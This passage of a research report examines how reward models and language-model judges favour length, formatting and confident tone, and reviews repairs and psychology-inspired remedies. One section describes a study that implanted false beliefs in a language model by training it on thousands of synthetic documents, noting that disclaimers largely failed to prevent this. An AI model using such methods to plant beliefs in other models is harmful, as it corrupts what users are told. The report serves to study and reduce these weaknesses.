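| RB2, Tulu 3 8B | 30.8% | 40.4% | 18.6% | 9.8% | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 12.4% | 79.8% | 68.7% |

Formatting changed the most verdicts in six of the seven models, and references changed few. An assertive tone changed 6% to 28% of verdicts. Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B and RB2 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy before the rewrite but were 12.6 points apart after it, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to Skywork V2's larger and cleaner preference data. That is plausible, but the models' training also differs in other ways.

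Bias sensitivity can overstate the effect of a feature because it doesn't count changes in the other direction. For Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, the rewrite turned 288 right verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts right, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.056). Most of these changes seem to come from the rewriting rather than a consistent bias. For the RB2 model on Llama 3.1 8B Base, the rewrite turned 639 right verdicts wrong and 182 wrong verdicts right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

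The average lead of the better answer also shrank in all seven models. In the RB2 model on Llama 3.1 8B Base, it fell from 2.64 to 1.44 points. The models may apply a fixed bonus or penalty for the features, or the features may make them less able to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Testing which explanation is right would require pairs in which both answers have the feature.

RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench both test scores for whole answers. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and neither benchmark shows whether these models respond more to smooth wording than to logic. The low accuracy on RM-Bench's hard mathematics pairs is a reason to investigate, but a model that scores one step at a time has less text to check and may find errors more easily. The crossed design described earlier could test this, using valid and invalid versions of the same step, each written in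 both smooth and awkward prose.

### When length and structure deserve credit

Correcting a reward model's bias toward length and formatting should not remove every link between presentation and reward. One line is enough to say how many chambers the Philippine legislature has, but explaining how a bill becomes law there takes several steps, which are easier to follow in a numbered list. Length and structure are part of a good answer to the second question, so a reward model that ignored them would be worse.

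Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose that a reward model should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Concise correct answers averaged 171 words, incorrect answers 184 and verbose correct answers 477. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured verbose answers. Several newer models more often scored an incorrect answer above a correct one when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

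Training on polished wrong answers may also overcorrect. Zhou and colleagues added such answers to the training data of a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and reduced its bias sensitivity to 9.3%, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. But the model was more accurate on the rewritten pairs (83.7%), most of which had the polish on the worse answer, than on the original pairs (77.2%). The added answers were always labeled worse, so the model may have learned to penalize polish. Alternatively, the rewritten pairs left after Gemini 2.5 Pro's check may have been easier to judge.

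For tone, a reward model should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a direct wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five reward models significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models may have learned from raters to penalise doubt, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

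### Removing a direction from the internal state

Fein and colleagues' repair treats a bias as a direction in the reward model's internal state. To find the direction for length, they average the final internal states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. If *h* is the internal state for a new answer and *p* is this direction, the repair replaces *h* with:

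*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Here *p* · *h* measures how far the state points in the verbose direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, nothing along that direction remains. If the score is a weighted sum of the internal state, with weights *w*, the repair changes it by:

change in score = −α(*w* · *p*)(*p* · *h*)

The factor *w* · *p* is the model's bonus for verbosity. The repair lowers the scores of verbose answers when this factor is positive and raises them when it is negative, so the same procedure can correct both the old preference for length and the newer penalty.

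Fein and colleagues found this on other data. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a Skywork model that had penalised verbosity, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. They also had the reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. The average size of the correlation for a given problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

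The repair needs no retraining and few labelled examples. Removing length bias lowered scores on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, by 0.8 percentage points, and removing several biases together lowered them by the same amount. Fein and colleagues call this no significant degradation, but they set the acceptable loss at five points, about the spread between the top five models on the leaderboard.

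The best removal strength also varies between models. In another test, a statement of low, medium or high confidence was added to correct answers to check whether the reward model scored high confidence above low mainly on questions it could answer. For one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it unchanged. Full removal can evidently discard useful information about confidence.

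The method did not work for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured agreement 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced support for users whether they were right or wrong.

It also leaves a bias that resembles fluency more closely than length does. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models relative to the others. The scores from all five reward models correlated with this relative predictability. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model may therefore favor text in a particular model's style, though the correlation does not prove this, because some models' typical answers may also be better. Fein and colleagues expect the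 bias to be hard to remove with a single correction, because style is mixed up with content.

### Setting neurons to their median

Shinoda and colleagues repair the reward model by adjusting individual neurons throughout it. They measure five features of each answer: its length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and the share of its words that also appear in the question. They then find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set these neurons to their median activity over 500 earlier examples, so the neurons have the same values whatever the answer's length or formatting.

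The method changes less than 2% of the neurons. It narrowly corrects the earlier example about autumn leaves. The wrong, well-formatted answer originally scored 0.016 points higher than the correct one, and afterward the correct answer scored 0.063 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this raises the predicted probability that the correct answer is preferred from 49.6% to 51.6%.

The changes on RM-Bench were also small. The table compares the repair with two simpler repairs that adjust the final score for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates the effect of length from the scores and subtracts it.

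| Version | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | FsfairX, overall | GRM 2B, easy | GRM 2B, hard | GRM 2B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| Estimated length effect | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Neurons set to median | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

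Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but for FsfairX it does so by changing almost nothing, which leaves a 40-point gap between them. The fixed penalty gave better overall accuracy for both models. Subtracting the estimated effect of length almost closed the gap for GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which then did better on hard pairs than on easy ones.

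The results were better when the repaired reward models chose training data for a language model. The neuron method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. It also raised the unadjusted rates. The fixed penalty lowered the unadjusted rates but achieved higher adjusted ones, 44.5% with GRM and 44.0% with FsfairX. The neuron method hardly changed the length of the answers, so it did not solve verbosity. With Gemma-2-9b-it, the adjusted rate rose by 2.4 points with FsfairX but by only 0.4 with GRM, and the unadjusted rate with GRM fell slightly.

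The main drawback is the search for how many neurons to change. Shinoda and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each reward model and chose about 21,000 neurons in one and 1,900 in the other. The method also corrects only for features that a program can count, which excludes a confident tone. Finally, a neuron that is active for long answers may carry information about their content, and replacing its activation with the median removes that information.

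### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer, the method by Liu, Miao and colleagues, edits only the weights that turn the internal state into a score. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and agreement with the user. An auxiliary network learns to recognize each feature from natural differences between answers and, for most features, from rewrites that add or remove it. For a feature with direction *C*, the edited weights are:

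*w*′ = *w* − λ × (*w* · *C*) / (*C* · *C*) × *C*

If *C* has length 1, this edit has the same effect on the score as Fein and colleagues' correction, with λ in place of α. The methods differ in how they find the direction and set the strength. Fein and colleagues find the direction by comparing verbose and concise answers that are all correct. Liu, Miao and colleagues find it from how the internal state varies with the feature across ordinary answers, where longer ones may also be better. Their edit could therefore remove some credit for useful detail along with the bias.

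For each feature, they choose the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much the edits would change the scores, without requiring labels for which answers are better. The fuller version combines up to four edits within the same two-point limit.

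The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. "Further training" means fine-tuning them on extra pairs designed to weaken the link between presentation and reward.

| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven style features | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena pairs where people chose the shorter answer | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

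These are the largest gains of the three repairs, but penalising polish would improve a reward model's score on all three tests. In RM-Bench's hard pairs and in JudgeBiasBench, the worse answer has more of the feature being tested. In the Arena pairs, people always chose the shorter answer, so a reward model that only penalised length would get every pair right.

The formula also allows overcorrection. At λ = 1, the score no longer varies with the feature along the chosen direction, and above 1 the effect reverses. For one reward model, BiasReducer set λ to 1.5 for length on the Arena pairs, which turns a bonus into a penalty half its size. The two-point limit on ordinary data restricts the damage, but accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs would measure the damage more directly.

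Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small language models with the original and edited reward models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess 100 answers from each. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. With the edited model, 58% of answers were needlessly verbose instead of 74%, and the quality rating was 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of verbose answers fell from 70% to 55%, and quality was almost the same, at 4.01 and 4.02. The shorter answers were therefore not obviously worse, though 100 answers are too few to rule out a small loss of quality.

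BiasReducer needs more preparation than Fein and colleagues' method, including nearly 67,000 labelled pairs to learn the directions and set their strength. It cannot correct a feature outside its list of seven, such as an invented reference, unless an edit for one of the seven happens to help. BiasReducer raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs from 26% to 45%, so wrong answers in a richer style still scored higher than correct ones more than half the time on average.

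## Remedies from psychology and their counterparts for models

Psychologists' remedies for the illusory truth effect change how people first read a statement or how they later judge it, because psychologists cannot edit a person's brain the way engineers can edit a reward model's weights or internal state to repair it. Many of these remedies have an equivalent for language models, but researchers have tried only a few.

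In the human experiments, a remedy works if it shrinks the gap in belief between repeated and new statements. Repetition raises belief in true and false statements about equally, so a successful remedy usually lowers belief in repeated truths too. It reduces the bias but may not make people better at telling true from false.

| Remedy for people | Procedure for a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a statement's truth on first reading | Rate each claim when it first appears, then again later | Partly tested |
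| Judge a statement's truth on first reading | Answer the question before seeing the candidate answers | Untested |
| Warn that some statements are false | Put the warning in the prompt, before or after the claims | Untested |
| Mark a particular statement as false | Train on documents that carry a disclaimer | Tested |
| Present statements as questions | Turn the first appearance of a claim into a question | Untested |
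| Explain where the ease comes from | Tell the model to ignore repetition or style | Partly tested |
| Think before judging | Require step-by-step analysis before the verdict | Tested |
| None | Check an answer's claims one at a time | Untested |
| None | Rewrite all answers in a uniform style | Untested |
| None | Supply a reference answer | Partly tested |

"Untested" means that no study discussed in this report tried the procedure against an effect of repetition or presentation. Other studies may have.

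### Judging truth at the first encounter

People are much less affected by repetition if they judge a statement's truth when they first read it. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23) after such a judgment, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after passive reading or listening. The effect was still smaller after truth judgments when they controlled for other differences between the studies.

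Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested whether judging truth on first reading removes the effect of repetition, using claims about invented brands. Labels identified the claims as advertising or as results of scientific studies, or gave no source. Advertising made up 20% of the claims for some participants and 60% for others. When 527 people simply read the claims, they later rated repeated ones as truer than new ones, however much advertising they had seen. The labels made no significant difference. When another 519 people rated each claim's truth on first reading, the effect of repetition disappeared at both levels of advertising.

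Bell and colleagues found that their results fit "truth-tagging", in which people store a verdict with each claim and sometimes retrieve it later, better than the explanation that people learn how trustworthy the first set of claims was as a whole. If people judged the set as a whole, more advertising should have made repeated claims less believable, but it did not. Claims labelled as advertising also kept slightly lower ratings in the second experiment. Forgetting the verdicts would explain why, in an earlier study, the effect of repetition returned after a week.

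Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that checking falsehoods for accuracy protected people from the illusory truth effect only if they knew enough to reject them. Bell and colleagues' participants were protected even though they could not have known anything about the invented brands. If they were repeating their earlier judgments, the remedy made them more consistent but not more accurate.

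The equivalent for a language model is to have it rate each claim when it first appears and again later. When Griffin and colleagues did this with GPT-3, repetition no longer raised its ratings, but GPT-3 may have copied its first rating from the prompt. A better test would compare these results with those from a prompt that keeps the claim but deletes the first rating. If repetition raised the ratings again, the remedy would depend on having the first rating in the prompt.

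A judge could similarly answer the user's question before seeing any candidate answers. The first call would contain only the question about the Philippine legislature, so the polished wrong answer could not influence the judge's answer. A second call would add the two candidates and the judge's own answer. But if the judge had wrongly answered "three", its mistake would count against the correct candidate. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that showing a judge earlier scores compromises its independence, and showing it its own earlier answer might do the same.

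### Warnings before and after reading

In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020), 220 students read 36 trivia claims that people in an earlier test had accepted 35% to 65% of the time. Some students were first warned that half the claims were false. Three to six days later, all the students rated the truth of these claims and 36 new ones. Across three experiments, repetition had more than twice as large an effect on students who were not warned before the first reading as on those who were. A warning given only before the truth ratings had no detectable influence.

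Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings given before exposure or before the test. The average effect was 0.34 in studies with a warning before exposure and 0.44 in those without one, but the difference was not significant after they controlled for other features. For warnings before the test, the average was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without one.

The averages for early warnings are in the same direction as Jalbert and colleagues' result, but only 41 of the 366 effects came from studies known to have given no warning before exposure, and for another 162 it was unclear from the reports whether there was one. Ye and colleagues also suggest that a warning adds little when people are already rating truth. Jalbert and colleagues assigned warnings at random and had people only read the claims, so their experiments are better evidence that an early warning can help. The meta-analysis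 shows that warnings explain little of the difference between existing studies.

A warning given after people have read the statements may still work if it gives them a strong reason to reject what they read. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, describes an experiment by Petrocelli, Rice and Curran with 293 students. Some were told that the writer of the statements had included obvious lies, and others that the writer had no regard for the truth. A warning before reading reduced the effect of repetition in every group. Only the warning about lies still worked when it came after reading. The pattern was the same in an experiment with 318 students who all knew that half the statements were false.

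An experimenter can place the same warnings before or after a set of claims in a prompt. The order could matter to a language model for a different reason than it does for people. In most language models, the internal state for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only a warning that comes before a claim can change how the model represents it. But the claim is still in the prompt when the model reaches a verdict, so a late warning might help a model more than it helps people, who may have forgotten what they read.

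### Marking particular statements as false

A cue about a particular statement gives people more information than a general warning. According to Ye and colleagues, the effect of repetition averaged 0.43 for statements without a cue and −0.18 for statements marked as false during exposure. On average, people rated the statements marked as false as less true than new ones. The negative average is based on 40 effects, and neither average controls for other differences between the studies.

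An exploratory analysis divided the false cues by type:

| Cue during exposure | Reported *g* | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Correction immediately after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Information that the source is unreliable | −0.73 | 16 |
| Qualifier such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Label | 0.04 | 5 |

These figures are probably differences from uncued statements, although Ye and colleagues present them as sizes of the repetition effect. Weighted by the number of effects, they average −0.68, which does not fit the overall average of −0.18 but is close to −0.66, the adjusted difference between statements with a false cue and statements without one.

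The meaning of the result for labels therefore depends on what 0.04 measures. Labels removed the effect of repetition without reversing it if 0.04 is the effect that remained, but they did nothing if it is the difference from uncued statements. The estimate rests on only five effects and its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.38, so some labels may work better than others. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the label "disputed" had little impact but the label "false" eliminated the repetition effect.

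### Training on documents labelled false

The closest equivalent for a model's long-term memory is to train the model on documents labeled as false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, while studying how to give language models false beliefs. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web text. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

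Slocum and colleagues added a line to the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious false claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Making the disclaimer more conspicuous did not help. When asked directly, the model easily recognized that the documents were false, but training on them still changed its answers.

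One explanation is the training objective. It penalizes the model whenever it fails to predict the next token, and learning the false fact helps the model predict thousands of documents, with or without a disclaimer. The objective does not reward the model for giving a different answer when a user later asks about cakes.

One instruction did prevent the false beliefs when Slocum and colleagues put it in the system prompt of the training conversations. It described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer gave answers based on the false facts. They suggest that the training affected a role the model was playing rather than its normal answers. The same instruction at the top of documents weakened belief but did not fully prevent it.

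The model adopted the facts about as strongly whether the documents cited invented experts and institutions, well-known ones, or none. People do respond to information about a source's reliability, but the experiments are not equivalent, because participants often learned that a source was always wrong, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only how credible the documents looked.

Their study tests falsity labels but not the illusory truth effect. For each fact, the model trained on about 20 million tokens of documents with explanations and supporting details, which gave it far more to learn from than a repeated sentence would. A closer test of the effect would train a model on short true and false statements, each seen a few times with or without a label, and compare its truth ratings for these with its ratings for new statements.

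### Turning claims into questions

*"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) tested whether repetition has less influence when people read a claim as a question. Some participants read "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", and others read "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Most probably did not know the answer. The table shows the effect of repetition in standard deviations.

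| Experiment | Participants | Statements | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 2 | 325 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 235 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

In the second experiment, some people saw questions only in the exposure phase and judged ordinary statements afterwards. The effect was about as small as for people who saw questions throughout, so its size depends on how people first read the claim.

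In the third experiment, everyone saw a mix of statements and questions. Questions still reduced the effect, but the effect for statements was also much smaller than before. People rated statements an average of 3.54 on a six-point scale, compared with about 4.16 in the first two experiments. The questions may have made people doubt the statements too, although the longer reading time could also have contributed.

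Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question leads people to think of alternatives, such as Australia instead of Bolivia. Repetition also raised certainty less for questions (0.12 standard deviations) than for statements (0.31). This fits the explanation, but it does not show that the smaller rise in certainty caused the smaller truth effect.

An experimenter could first show a language model a claim as a question, then ask it to rate the truth of the claim as a statement. Because the two forms share most of their words, the question should still make the statement easier to predict. If the truth rating rose less after a question than after a statement, the model would be responding to the earlier assertion, not just to familiar words. Another condition could ask the model to list alternative answers first, since it may not consider any unprompted.

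Turning assertions into questions is less suitable for web pages. A reliable page's statement that Bolivia has the largest deposits is evidence, and rewording it as a question removes that evidence along with any effect of repetition.

### Explaining the ease, or telling a judge to ignore it

In the experiment described earlier, Nadarevic and Aßfalg reduced the effect by explaining it to people and telling them how to prevent it. Jalbert and colleagues point out that more general warnings did not work. They also cite evidence that urging people to be accurate reduces the influence of perceptual fluency more than that of repetition.

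The nearest equivalent for a language model is an instruction to ignore repetition or style, but it has to specify which features to ignore. Such instructions have had mixed results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites a comparison of six cognitive biases in which telling models about a bias was an effective remedy, and another study in which anchoring resisted the usual remedies. Schuster and colleagues found that an instruction to disregard repetition helped only partly. Most of the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues favoured English answers even when instructed to ignore language.

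Researchers could test an instruction to ignore formatting by running the crossed design described earlier with and without the instruction. If the instruction works, the judge should choose plain correct answers over polished wrong ones more often. If the judge also chooses plain wrong answers over polished correct ones more often, the instruction has made it penalize polish.

### Step-by-step analysis before the verdict

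In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared ways to reduce bias in five language model judges from 2024 and 2025. In one test, the judges compared 50 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The two answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain prose. Bias, measured as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

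Some preference for Markdown may be reasonable if it makes an answer easier to read. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people often disagreed with each other, so their choices are a weak standard, but the gap suggests that most judges gave formatting too much weight.

Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. It did not reduce the preference for padding. The table shows that preference, measured the same way, and accuracy on LLMBar, a set of questions in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features.

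| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, analysis first | LLMBar, basic prompt | LLMBar, analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 80.0% | 83.0% |

The preference for padding rose in four judges, though with 50 pairs the changes in individual judges could be chance. A long answer may give the judge more points to praise. LLMBar is more relevant to truth because one answer is clearly better, and only Claude improved significantly on it. Newer judges often reason before answering anyway, so being told to do so may help them less.

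Scoring rubrics that asked for separate scores for accuracy, relevance and other qualities left LLMBar accuracy almost unchanged in four judges and lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 58.5%. Showing the answers in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed lowered accuracy in all five judges, because a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders would avoid forcing a tie.

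### Removing presentation from the comparison

Researchers can remove differences in presentation before the judge sees the answers, instead of asking the judge to ignore them. Soumik recommends giving answers a uniform format but does not test this. Deleting headings and bold markers is simple, but making length and tone uniform requires rewriting, which carries the risks to content described earlier. A uniform style also hides real differences in clarity, so it suits tests of truth better than tests of overall quality.

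Checking claims one at a time removes even more of the presentation. A language model splits each answer into short factual claims, and a judge checks each claim in a separate call, so a confident tone in one paragraph cannot affect the verdict on another. But scoring answers by their share of correct claims can bring back a preference for length. Suppose the question is how many chambers the Philippine legislature has. A long answer with 11 correct background facts and the false claim that there are three chambers would score 92%, while a short answer that correctly says there are two but gets the year of an election wrong would score 50%. The scoring has to give more weight to the claim that answers the question, or require that claim to be correct before counting the others.

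A judge given a reference answer can check the candidates against it instead of relying on their polish. For the Philippine question, the prompt would state that the legislature has two chambers, and the judge would check which candidate agrees. Soumik ran a version with reference answers but did not include it in the main comparison. The method works only where someone already has a reliable answer, and a wrong reference could mislead the judge.

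*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) replaces the judge with 52 programs, written by a language model, that score answers by explicit criteria. The tests covered four biases, including rich formatting and unsupported references. On average, biased answers won 20.3% of comparisons, a reduction of 23.7% relative to a judge based on Qwen2.5-14B. When answers were changed to add these biases, the programs kept the same decision only 64% of the time. A program that resists formatting may still fail to recognize a false claim.

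Another approach corrects the judge's probabilities afterwards. CallM, introduced in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), uses multicalibration, which adjusts predictions so that they match observed outcomes within many groups of examples. If a judge gave formatted answers an average 80% chance of being preferred, but people chose them 57% of the time, the correction would lower the judge's probabilities for that group. In tests, CallM reduced such errors and improved the judges' predictions of human preferences. It can therefore correct a judge's bias relative to people, but removing biases that people share would require labels based on checked facts.

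### Memory and attention in people and models

Several human remedies work because people forget or read without much thought. When people judge whether a claim is true as they first read it, their memory of the verdict fades within days. A verdict in a model's prompt stays available word for word, so its benefit need not fade, but a mistaken verdict also keeps its influence. If developers delete the verdict to save space, the model loses it completely.

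Labeling a claim as false has a similar problem, because people may remember the claim but forget the label. In a prompt, the model can read the label and the claim together, and the more likely risk is that it overreacts, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that carried a note about copied sources. In training, the model may learn the claim without learning to apply the label later, as Slocum and colleagues found. A successful test of labels in a prompt is therefore weak evidence that labels will work in training data.

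Remedies that make people pay more attention may also work differently in language models. A question or an accuracy instruction can make a person stop and search their memory, but an instruction adds computation for a model only if the model writes more before its verdict. Researchers should therefore test accuracy instructions with and without written reasoning, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the additional steps.

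Most reward models give a score without following instructions or writing an analysis, so they cannot use remedies that require either. Developers can instead put answers in a uniform style before scoring or correct the reward model after training. A uniform style needs testing, since a reward model trained mostly on formatted answers might judge unformatted ones less accurately.
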